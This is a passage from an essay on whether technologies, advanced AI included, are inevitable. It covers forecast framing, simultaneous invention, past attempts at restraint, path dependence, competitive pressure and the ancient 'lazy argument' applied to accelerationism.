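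To calculate with his term, we have to choose a probability that counts as close enough to certainty. Suppose we choose 95%, and the two hazard rates above are the lowest and highest that any realistic policy could produce. The chance of arrival passes 95% in year 29 at the higher rate and in year 59 at the lower one. The technology is then 59-inevitable but not 29-inevitable, because at the lower rate there is still a 23% chance that it has not arrived after 29 years. People who want to hasten or delay the technology are arguing about the thirty years in between.

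A forecast given as a number of years also needs a starting date. The writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years predicting success within thirty years. Vinge cited this in 1993 to explain why he gave his own forecast in calendar dates, 2005 to 2030, which avoided what he called "relative-time ambiguity". Readers in 2031 will be able to check whether he was right, which they could not do if he had said that AI was always thirty years away or that it would come eventually.

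### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Some writers deliberately leave the date out. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, according to which people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease". A possible technology is one consistent with the laws of physics and with material constraints. A capability is something people can do, such as seeing each other while they talk across an ocean, so it need not come from any particular machine.

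Bostrom argues that today's choices about research affect when people obtain a capability, but not whether they do. If nobody funds the direct route, someone may stumble on an indirect one, or general advances in instruments and understanding may eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of how long this can take. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating screw a few centuries before anyone flew a helicopter. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s. The workshops of his time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, but engineers didn't finish building most of it until 1991. By then electronic computers had been doing such calculations for decades, so the capability had arrived without Babbage's machine, by the sort of indirect route that Bostrom describes.

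The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though research in general continues. Bostrom also allows that someone might find the conjecture broadly plausible and look for exceptions.

The conjecture also applies only if research continues, so it predicts nothing if humanity dies out, or if civilisation collapses and never recovers. A ban on one field would not end research, because scientists would carry on in all the others. Anyone who accepts the conjecture therefore has to expect that every such ban on an important capability will eventually fail, or that people will find a way round it.

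That is a bold prediction, and it is hard to test because no finite delay could refute it. If nobody has cloned a human by 2300, a defender can answer that we have not waited long enough. Historical cases can still make the conjecture more or less plausible.

Sandberg concedes that the conjecture is not strictly true. Intelligent life has finite resources and time, and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there are some quite simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this complaint uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can achieve all the significant capabilities, or could achieve a missing one if it needed or wanted to. But that last condition weakens the conjecture considerably, because the fact that people could build something if they wanted to does not imply that they will. Sandberg replies that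 a whole civilisation need not want it, since one person or a small group may be enough. This reply is more convincing for something a few people can make in a garage than for something that needs a national budget.

Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only the event. Bostrom writes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, on the choices of individuals and institutions, and on chance. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes, he says of a technology that it also matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", and goes on to argue for steering technological development.

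The order in which technologies arrive is partly fixed, because some depend on others. Nobody could build a telescope without clear glass, and Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight. But Sandberg argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, so their order could easily have been different. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, he thinks, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the New World, and the same technologies would have arrived in the end with many fewer deaths.

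### Predictions that people can upset

Bostrom's conjecture is a conditional prediction, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An unconditional prediction states that Y will happen. Karl Popper thought conditional predictions were the normal kind in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so they know that the necessary conditions will hold. Human society has none of these properties. Popper also warned against confusing laws with trends, such as technical progress, because a trend can change when the conditions behind it change.

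This does not rule out all long-range forecasts about society. Bostrom points out that we may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out and still be confident that she will have reached her destination after five hours. But this forecast is conditional, since it depends on her still wanting to get there and on nothing blocking the road.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Prediction and Politics* (1963) that every prediction depends on conditions. He was addressing his fellow socialists, many of whom regarded the fall of capitalism as inevitable. He pointed out that even a lit fuse makes an explosion inevitable only on certain conditions, for example that rain does not put out the flame and that Britain does not sink beneath the sea. We can be sure that nothing will interfere with tides and eclipses, but we often can't be sure of this with societies, partly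 because people may learn about the prediction and change what they do.

His example was the pig cycle in Britain between the wars. When few farmers bred pigs, pork was expensive and feed was cheap, so many farmers started breeding them. The price of pork then fell and the price of feed rose, and many farmers gave up at about the same time. Pork became scarce again, and the cycle repeated. An economist with the right figures could have predicted the next glut, but only as long as the farmers did not notice the pattern. A farmer who noticed it could breed pigs while everyone else was getting out, then sell when prices were high.

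Later research broadly supports him. Hayes and Schmitz (1987), in *Hog Cycles and Countercyclical Production Response*, found that outside shocks sometimes start a predictable cycle in pork prices, which then disappears as it would if some producers were acting against it. The cycle normally repeats several times before enough of them catch on. Cycles can also end for other reasons. Griffith and Rathnayake (2025), in *Is There Still a Pig Cycle in Australia?*, note that earlier researchers expected the Australian cycle to weaken because the industry was shifting to large specialist farms.

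MacIntyre went too far when he claimed that capitalists had ended economic slumps in the same way, by learning to manage the economy. Britain was in recession again by 1974. Knowing about a pattern may weaken it for a while without ending it. MacIntyre stressed that awareness is necessary but not sufficient to escape a pattern, since there may be no alternative, or none that enough people prefer.

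That qualification matters for technology. Many claims of inevitability rely on a social pattern in which companies and governments race to build something because each expects the others to. They can all become aware of this, but whereas a pig farmer who recognizes the cycle makes money by going against it, a company that slows down alone may lose the race. It needs some assurance that its rivals will slow down too. The prediction that the race will continue is therefore more robust than the prediction of another pork glut, but it still depends on the racers failing to reach an agreement.

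### How to rewrite a claim of inevitability

Take the claim "lab-grown meat is inevitable". The following steps turn it into something that people can check.

1. Describe the event precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. If "lab-grown meat" means a single burger, it arrived in 2013. A tenth of all the meat sold in the European Union is a different matter.
2. Give a calendar date and a probability.
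3. Write down the conditions that the forecast takes for granted, and separate those about nature from those about people. Vinge's "if the technological Singularity can happen" is about what is possible, whereas Bostrom's "if" is about whether people carry on doing research.
4. Change the conditions about people to the most different thing that a realistic actor might do, and estimate the probability again. Remember that people may change course because they have heard the forecast.
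5. Make separate forecasts about the technology's form and values, or admit that you don't have any.

The result might read: "If the EU allows its sale and research funding stays at about today's level, there is a 60% chance that lab-grown meat will make up a tenth of the meat sold in the EU by the end of 2045. If the EU bans its sale, the chance is 5%." These numbers are invented, but anyone who believed them should not call the outcome inevitable by 2045, because it depends so much on one decision. If the probabilities were 97% and 95%, "inevitable" would be fair, although a ban might still delay the outcome from 2030 to 2044.

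## Weigh the evidence that it cannot be stopped or changed

Nobody can rerun the nineteenth century without Alexander Graham Bell to see whether the telephone still appears, so people who call technologies inevitable have to rely on indirect evidence. Most of that evidence concerns whether a technology appears at all. It gets weaker for claims about when the technology appears, what form it takes and what values it reflects.

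### Simultaneous invention

Barnett and colleagues use three cases to argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whoever happens to be working on them. On 14 February 1876 Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that smelters still use to make aluminium. In the spring of 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines about a month apart.

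*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the classic paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, from sunspots and calculus to the typewriter. Most are scientific or mathematical results, and some of the groupings are loose. One entry groups Gregor Mendel, who had worked out his laws of heredity by 1865, with three botanists who reached similar results in 1900. This is good evidence that someone else would have found Mendel's laws without him, but the botanists reached their results 35 years later.

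Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further. In a 1961 paper quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. For example, Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and other scientists found them again after his death. If he had published them promptly, nobody would have had a reason to repeat the work, and the results would look like the achievements of a lone genius. Merton may well be right, but his hypothesis is hard to refute, because a discovery that only one person makes doesn't count against it.

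Merton was more careful two years later. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. He worried about funders who wanted to save money by paying only one team to work on each problem. If they cut the number of teams far enough, he warned, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

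These cases are evidence that the world could have done without any one of the inventors, but not that it would have got aluminium or jet engines if governments had opposed them. Nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult, who had read the same chemistry and worked when dynamos had recently made electricity cheap enough for both of them. Whittle and von Ohain lived in countries that were rearming for war.

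### What the lists leave out

To measure how common simultaneous invention is, researchers need to start from a list of important inventions rather than a list of coincidences. Those who have done so find that it is very common. Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, almost all of which were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. The exceptions often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, reached a similar conclusion in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* after reviewing about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970.

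Ordinary discoveries are much less often made independently by separate people or teams. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared database, separate teams worked out the same or closely related structures in 2.9% of cases between 1999 and 2017. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

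Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54% to 67%. But important ideas attract more researchers. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, a figure Clancy picks for illustration, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years falls to 12%. He concludes that the central parts of human knowledge don't depend on any one researcher, but minor discoveries can. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody sees in advance, because few people are looking for them.

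AGI is nearly the opposite case, since many people already believe it would be enormously important. This part of the evidence favours those who expect AGI.

These figures cover only inventions that somebody has made. If a useful device was within reach in 1900 and nobody has thought of it since, it appears on no list. The figures therefore can't show how many possible inventions never get made, which matters most for sweeping claims such as Bostrom's completion conjecture.

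### Isolated societies

Barnett and colleagues also describe Hernán Cortés's arrival in Mexico in 1519. Aztec and Spanish civilisation had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids around public squares, currency, dyed cotton cloth, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

This is evidence that some inventions don't depend on a lucky accident in one place. But the Spaniards had invented few of these things themselves. Farming reached Spain from the Middle East, and the numeral zero came from India through the Arab world. The fair comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, a sample of two. People in the Americas had also not developed iron smelting or ocean-going fleets by 1519. In ancient Mexico, people made small figurines with wheels but no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

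The dates differ even more. Mesopotamians were writing more than two thousand years before the earliest known writing in the Americas. In Australia, where people lived largely cut off from other continents for tens of thousands of years, nobody developed writing or smelted metal before Europeans came. Barnett and colleagues say that societies converge when they face similar problems and have similar resources, so they could reply that Australia's were different. That may be true, but their claim then depends heavily on that condition, and to use it in a forecast, we would need to know in advance which differences matter.

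Modern science provides a better-documented test, because wars have sometimes cut researchers off from one another. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of their papers suggest that scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics with each year of the war. The work of American and Soviet mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

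But the same two blocs launched their first satellites less than four months apart. They were hardly isolated, since both had copied ideas from captured German rockets and each was watching the other. Still, the contrast fits Clancy's trunk and twigs. Rivals tend to reach the same prominent goals, but the details of what they learn on the way can differ a lot.

### How long inventions wait

If technologies appeared as soon as they became possible, people could predict when each would appear from its prerequisites. In an essay that the blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces at length, Potter tried to measure the delay between when inventions became possible and when they appeared. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate the earliest date at which people could plausibly have made each major invention on his list, and the earliest date at which making it would have been straightforward.

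Claude estimated when each of 166 inventions first became plausible and when it became straightforward. About 90% came no more than 50 years after they became straightforward, and for more than half, the average gap was ten years or less. But 30 inventions came on average more than a century after they were first plausible, and eight came more than a thousand years after. The delays have shrunk. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters came within ten years of becoming straightforward and all came within fifty. Medical inventions had the longest delays and electronic ones the shortest.

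Potter calls these estimates an AI's best guesses, and they may be too neat, because an invention can easily seem straightforward once we know how it works. His list also leaves out anything that was possible by 1970 but nobody had yet made. Even so, the estimates make a two-thousand-year wait for a modern electronic device look unlikely, though they are quite consistent with a wait of ten or thirty years.

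A long gap between when an invention becomes possible and when it appears doesn't always need a special explanation. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. Elisha Otis's safety brake for lifts had little use before steam engines made tall lifts practical. Other inventions, including Potter's example of the safety pin, seem to have been both possible and useful long before anyone thought of them.

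For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, only about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But that computing power existed partly because people had spent the previous decade buying chips for AI. If companies and governments had invested less, it would have come later, and the gap could still have been two years. A short gap between a prerequisite and an invention therefore doesn't show that the date of either was inevitable.

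### Four attempts at restraint

The most direct evidence comes from cases where people tried to hold a technology back.

**Human cloning.** Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, so the technical obstacles to cloning humans can probably be overcome. Yet thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. A single team could change that, just as He Jiankui's team created the first gene-edited babies in 2018. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

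Opponents greatly slowed nuclear power in some countries but did not end it worldwide. US regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, partly because of safety fears and partly because reactors had become so expensive. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023. But American reactors still produce nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, and China is building many more, so Borretti exaggerates in *On Inevitability* by calling nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere".

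**Nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland both considered building a bomb but decided against it. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The treaty and these national decisions came too late to prevent the bomb's invention, but they seem to have done a lot to limit its spread.

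In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann released his free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority decode messages, but the chip had failed by 1996. In 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules.

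Barnett and colleagues attribute the success or failure of restraint to how much people gain from a technology. They say restraint works when a substitute is nearly as good or when the advantage is slow to arrive. Countries without nuclear power can burn gas, for example, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit. But they argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match.

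This rule fits cloning and nuclear power well. Its hardest case is nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues propose as a better test because nothing else is as powerful. They emphasise that many countries built them. But many more could have and didn't. A determinist could reply that American protection is a substitute for having a bomb. That explains West Germany and Japan well, but it explains Sweden and Switzerland less well, because they were neutral. And if we can call anything that made restraint possible a "substitute" after the event, no case could count against the rule.

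The rule also leaves out how hard a technology is to make in secret. A nuclear bomb gives a government far more power than an encryption program like PGP does, yet encryption spread much faster. One reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can often find, while anyone with a computer could copy PGP. So there are at least three things to ask about a technology someone wants to restrain: how big and how quick its advantage is, whether something else would do instead, and whether making it requires something scarce and visible.

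Some of the other examples in the essay are weaker. Catholic monarchs who licensed and censored printers failed to stop Protestantism, but they were trying to control what people printed, and they used printing presses themselves. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery is a better example, since smugglers carried the designs abroad. Four or six famous cases can't give us a reliable success rate for attempts to stop a technology. Determinists and their critics each remember the cases that support their view, and neither side can count projects that people quietly abandoned before they were named.

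### Keyboards and reactors

A technology that was bound to arrive may not have had to take the form it did. Economists call it path dependence when early, perhaps accidental events settle which of several designs wins, because switching later costs too much.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, which offices bought because typists already knew the layout. He thought this had locked people into a poor design. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it made them fast enough that the training paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

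Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's study badly designed and suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists trained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day. The typists needed about 25 days to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than a comparison group that had stayed with QWERTY.

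Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about Dvorak. But QWERTY could be a good layout without being the only one that could have become standard. French typists mostly use AZERTY, and German typists mostly use QWERTZ. When several designs are about equally good, chance can determine which one people adopt, and they then have little reason to switch.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan described a choice with higher stakes. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. Cowan traced their success to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly in the 1950s, its engineers knew light water best. American subsidies then helped to sell the design in Europe. By the time rival designs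 were ready, light-water reactors had a long lead in experience. Some engineers thought that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have been better with as much development, but this is difficult to check because they never received it. Canada did build heavy-water reactors and Britain gas-cooled ones, so physics allowed at least three workable designs.

### Competition as a filter

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has offered perhaps the best explanation of why technology might follow a fixed course even though people make real choices. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he calls the mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". It works in roughly three steps:

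1. Groups, such as states and companies, adopt different technologies and ways of organising themselves.
2. Some of these make a group richer or stronger in war. Groups that adopt them conquer their rivals, outgrow them, or frighten them into copying.
3. Over time, the technologies that help groups compete become widespread, including in places where most people never wanted them.

Japan could ignore Western technology only as long as no country that had it came to threaten Japan. From the 1630s its rulers restricted contact with most foreigners, and during two centuries of peace they had little need to keep up with European weapons. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways, modern guns and a conscript army.

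Dafoe's theory works best on a large scale. A historian of one factory will see managers and workers arguing over which machine to buy, while someone who compares continents over several centuries will see nearly everybody industrialise. The theory also needs strong competition. People have more freedom to choose where one power dominates, where rivals reach an agreement they can enforce, or where a group is isolated. Finally, competition only filters out differences that affect who wins. Accident can therefore settle a country's keyboard layout more easily than its choice of rifles, which can affect who wins a war.

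So the theory gives some support to inevitability of form, but mainly for broad features that bring a large advantage. Those features need not be good for people. For example, if surveillance made states more stable and powerful, competition would favour it.

Barnett and colleagues come close to saying that competition also fixes the values a technology serves when they argue that certain "technological and social structures must emerge" at given stages of development. The Aztecs and the Spanish, for example, both had kings and bureaucrats. But North and South Korea started from the same culture in 1945, have been military rivals ever since, and both have railways, missiles and computers, yet the North is a hereditary dictatorship and the South is a democracy. Since decades of competition have not made the two alike, we should be wary of claims about which values a future technology will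 have to serve.

### Advanced AI in late 2026

Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He counts only two frontier AI companies, both in the same city, and says they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance a little. The few people who know how to do this work keep moving between companies. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which even North Korea managed to build.

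His count is a bit low, since Google also trains models at or near the frontier, and several Chinese companies are not far behind. But few organisations could train such models, and those that can depend on advanced chips, most of which are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. A government that wanted to slow them down would know which companies to target. Merton's warning to funders also applies here, because with fewer teams it is less certain that one will succeed by any particular date.

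The pressure to continue is very strong, however. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately set the pace of the whole field. This is close to Dafoe's mechanism. But the statement also says that society may need the option of buying time, which would make no sense if no one could control the pace.

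Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make restraint harder. The best of them are Chinese and only some months behind the leading models. If only the American companies stopped, others would probably reach the same level fairly soon, although they might progress more slowly without the leaders' products to learn from. Reaching a given level of ability also tends to get cheaper as chips and methods improve, so more organisations can afford it each year. The concentration of AI is therefore better evidence that people could delay it than that they could prevent it for good.

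AI is a mixed case on the three questions about restraint. It promises large and quick advantages, as nuclear weapons do, and it has no close substitute for many purposes. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips and huge data centres, which, like uranium plants, are hard to hide. But once someone has published a trained model, people can copy it as easily as PGP, so restraint would have to work before publication. Drago, in his essay for the Cosmos Institute, suggests instead that we build an AI equivalent of renewable energy that keeps people in charge. If Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint works where there are good substitutes, that is a reason to develop some.

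Borretti thinks America and China could agree to stop, because if Americans can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese. The argument depends on both governments being convinced of the danger. If either thinks AI is merely risky and that the winner would gain enormously, it still has a reason to race.

### Why the two sides read history differently

People who look at this evidence come to very different conclusions, and more technical knowledge doesn't necessarily bring them together. Mark Fisher and his co-author John Severini divide them into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the disagreement comes down to three questions that are not really technical:

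- Is intelligence possible in something that isn't alive, and would we recognise it?
- How far back should we look for trends, and how far forward can we project them?
- Will progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees one accelerating process going back to the Big Bang. The economist Daron Acemoglu declined to forecast AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead. Because they differ so much on which history is relevant, they could agree on every fact about current AI models and still disagree about the future.

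Even people who use the same method can disagree. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve, with fast growth that eventually levels off, but he thinks a new and steeper curve always takes over. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that technological progress as a whole may be one S-curve and that we are near its middle. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so the data so far can fit either view.

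Some of the forecasts have already failed, so Fisher and Severini are too pessimistic in thinking that nobody can settle these questions scientifically. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve in 2005 and expected internet use to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has reached around 92%.

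The sceptics' best statistical evidence is a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, who estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep progress at the same rate. This is a good reason to doubt that exponential growth will continue by itself. But AI might do a growing share of the research, so effort could increase much faster than the number of scientists. Fisher and Severini were writing in January 2025, and AI has improved rapidly since. Even Borretti, who rejects inevitability, says that in five years AI went from barely being able to write a sentence to carrying out cyberattacks by itself. Such fast progress is a problem for sceptics who expected it to stall soon, but it doesn't show that governments could not stop it.

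Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AGI's inevitability speeds up the race to build it. If they are right, today's huge investments are not independent evidence that AGI is inevitable, because investors made them partly in response to that belief.

The table gives a rough rating of the evidence for each claim, first for technology in general and then for advanced AI.

| Claim | Technology in general | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
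|---|---|---|
| Event | Strong for important capabilities that many people are looking for and nobody seriously opposes. Weak for inventions whose value few people foresee. | Fairly strong, unless the main governments agree to stop and keep to the agreement for a very long time. |
| Date | Weak. Since 1900 most delays seem to have been short, but regulation has held some technologies back for decades. | Weak. Few organisations can advance the frontier, so policy could plausibly change the date by years. |
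| Form | Moderate for broad features that decide who wins a competition. Weak for details, where accident and early choices matter. | Moderate for AI that does valuable work with little human help. Weak for its design and for who controls it. |
| Values | Very weak. Rival societies have used the same technologies for opposite ends. | Very weak. Competition may favour some aims over others, but nobody has shown which. |

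## Ask whether anyone's effort changes the outcome

If the evidence does show that a technology is bound to arrive, working on it seems pointless, even to people who want it. Ancient philosophers debated a general version of this puzzle, which they called the lazy argument.

### Why call a doctor?

Cicero discusses the lazy argument in *On Fate*, which he wrote in 44 BC. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to send for a doctor:

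1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated to do one or the other.
4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

This argument must contain a mistake, because the same reasoning would show that there is no point in eating, or in looking before you cross a road. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, could not reject the argument by denying line 3, because he believed fate determines everything.

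He answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, that some outcomes are simple and others are conjoined with their causes. A simple outcome happens whatever you do, as death does for any mortal. A conjoined outcome happens only through something else. A man who is going to wrestle tomorrow needs an opponent, so it would be silly to infer that he will wrestle whether or not one turns up. Similarly, if a patient is going to recover because a doctor treats her, her recovery and her treatment are "co-fated". Both will happen, but it can still be true that she would die without the treatment, so line 1 is false.

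This reply doesn't require a belief in fate. It needs only the difference between "it will happen" and "it will happen whatever I do".

Someone who asks "Why help along what is certain?" is making the lazy argument about technology, and an accelerationist can answer as Chrysippus did. AGI will come because people will work on it, and it would not come if they all stopped. But this answer creates a problem for the accelerationist, because it makes the arrival of AGI depend on what people do.

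An outcome can also depend on people in general without depending on anyone in particular. A popular restaurant will be full on Saturday night whether or not you book a table, but not if everybody stays at home. Similarly, many claims that a technology will arrive "whatever we do" are plausible if "we" means any one of us, but much less plausible if it means all of us.

The Stoics Zeno and Chrysippus reportedly compared people to a dog tied to a cart. The dog can follow willingly or be dragged, but it ends up in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Chrysippus meant that outcomes arrive regardless of our actions, since that would bring back the lazy argument. But the picture fits the argument that we should embrace a technology because we can't stop it. A sensible dog would trot along to avoid the bruises, but it would gain nothing by running, because the cart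 would not get there any sooner.

### A party to support an eclipse

Marxists faced the same puzzle in politics. The *Communist Manifesto* calls the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the working class "equally inevitable". Critics often single out this line, according to Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability* (2024). Gasper's *Is Marxism deterministic?* treats it as a rhetorical flourish, because Marx and Engels say a few pages earlier that class struggle can also end in "the common ruin of the contending classes". But many of their followers believed socialism was literally inevitable and still organised parties and strikes to bring it about.

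In *Historical Materialism* (1921), the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin describes a dilemma that Rudolf Stammler, a German philosopher of law, posed for socialists. If socialism is as certain as an eclipse of the sun, nobody needs to organise a party for it, just as nobody would organise a party to support an eclipse. If socialists do need a party, then socialism might not come.

Bukharin replied that an eclipse would still happen if everyone died, but social changes happen only through what people want and do. He thought socialism was inevitable because certain classes were bound to fight for it, in circumstances that made their victory certain. He admitted that Marxists could not say when socialism would come, because they knew the direction of social change but not its speed.

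Georgi Plekhanov, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), had already given a more careful reply. He thought that only people in a lunatic asylum would plan to assist an eclipse, because human action is not among its causes. Where human action is among the causes, he said, the puzzle comes from bad arithmetic:

1. An event A will happen when a certain sum of circumstances, S, is complete.
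2. Part of S exists already, and the rest will exist by time T.
3. A man who wants A to happen hears this forecast, exclaims "Good!" and goes to sleep until T.
4. But S included his own work, a. So at time T the sum is only S − a.

Someone else, alarmed by the man's apathy, may do the work instead. If this person contributes b, the sum is S − a + b, and A happens on time if b equals a. But if the man was a capable worker and nobody replaces him, A will happen later than forecast, less fully, or not at all.

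For example, suppose a project needs 37 years of work by one researcher, and 37 researchers share it equally. They should finish in a year. If one of them leaves and nobody takes over, the other 36 will finish about ten days late. (Real projects rarely divide so evenly.)

The possibility that A will not happen at all is a problem for Plekhanov, since an event that one man can prevent by falling asleep hardly seems inevitable. He would answer that the forecaster had miscounted here too, by relying on a man who would fall asleep. A correct forecast would allow for the people who give up, the people who replace them, and the encouragement supporters draw from thinking history is on their side. This answer is coherent, but it makes A inevitable only given everything people will in fact do. A could be certain in this sense and still be easy to prevent, if the people who could prevent it are certain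 not to try.

Plekhanov is also talking about a man who already "sympathises" with A. The arithmetic gives that man a reason to work for A, but it doesn't show that A is worth having. Someone who dreads A can use the same arithmetic to estimate what she would achieve by withdrawing her own labour or persuading others to withdraw theirs.

Beliefs about inevitability can also change how much effort people make. Plekhanov mentions the Puritans, who believed that God had settled everything in advance and were still, in his view, the most energetic party in seventeenth-century England. He expected belief in an event's inevitability to discourage many of its opponents, making the event more likely, but to drive some to fight harder out of despair.

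The philosopher G. A. Cohen put the Marxist reply more briefly in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). In a passage quoted by the socialist website Left Voice, he says that revolution is inevitable because of what rational people will do, not despite it. He returned to the puzzle in a 1986 paper, "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism". His 1978 formula answers Stammler by explaining how a revolution could be certain and still need revolutionaries. But if enough other people are bound to take part, the revolution can probably succeed without any one worker, so she might prefer to stay at home.

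One answer is that her effort could change how the revolution happens, or how soon, as in Marx's remark about shortening the birth-pangs. In the preface to *Capital Volume One*, Marx writes of tendencies "working with iron necessity towards inevitable results", but he expected the coming upheaval on the Continent to be more brutal or more humane depending on how far the working class had developed. He wrote that conditions were much worse in German factories than in English ones because Germany had nothing like the Factory Acts, which limited working hours and sent inspectors into English mills. He urged other countries to learn from these laws. So although Marx thought the process was inevitable, some of the measures he recommended restrained industry.

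### If people can hasten it, they can delay it

One can also put Stammler's objection to accelerationists by asking whether anything people might realistically do could change when the technology arrives.

- If not, hastening achieves nothing, and people who want the technology might as well go to sleep until it comes.
- If so, delay is possible too. Suppose that extra effort would bring the technology in 2040 instead of 2045. People who withhold that effort leave the date at 2045, and people who abandon work already under way may push it back further.

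An accelerationist has to choose the second answer. That means giving up one popular objection to slowing down, which is that the timetable is out of human hands. (Slowing down might still be very difficult, or a bad idea.)

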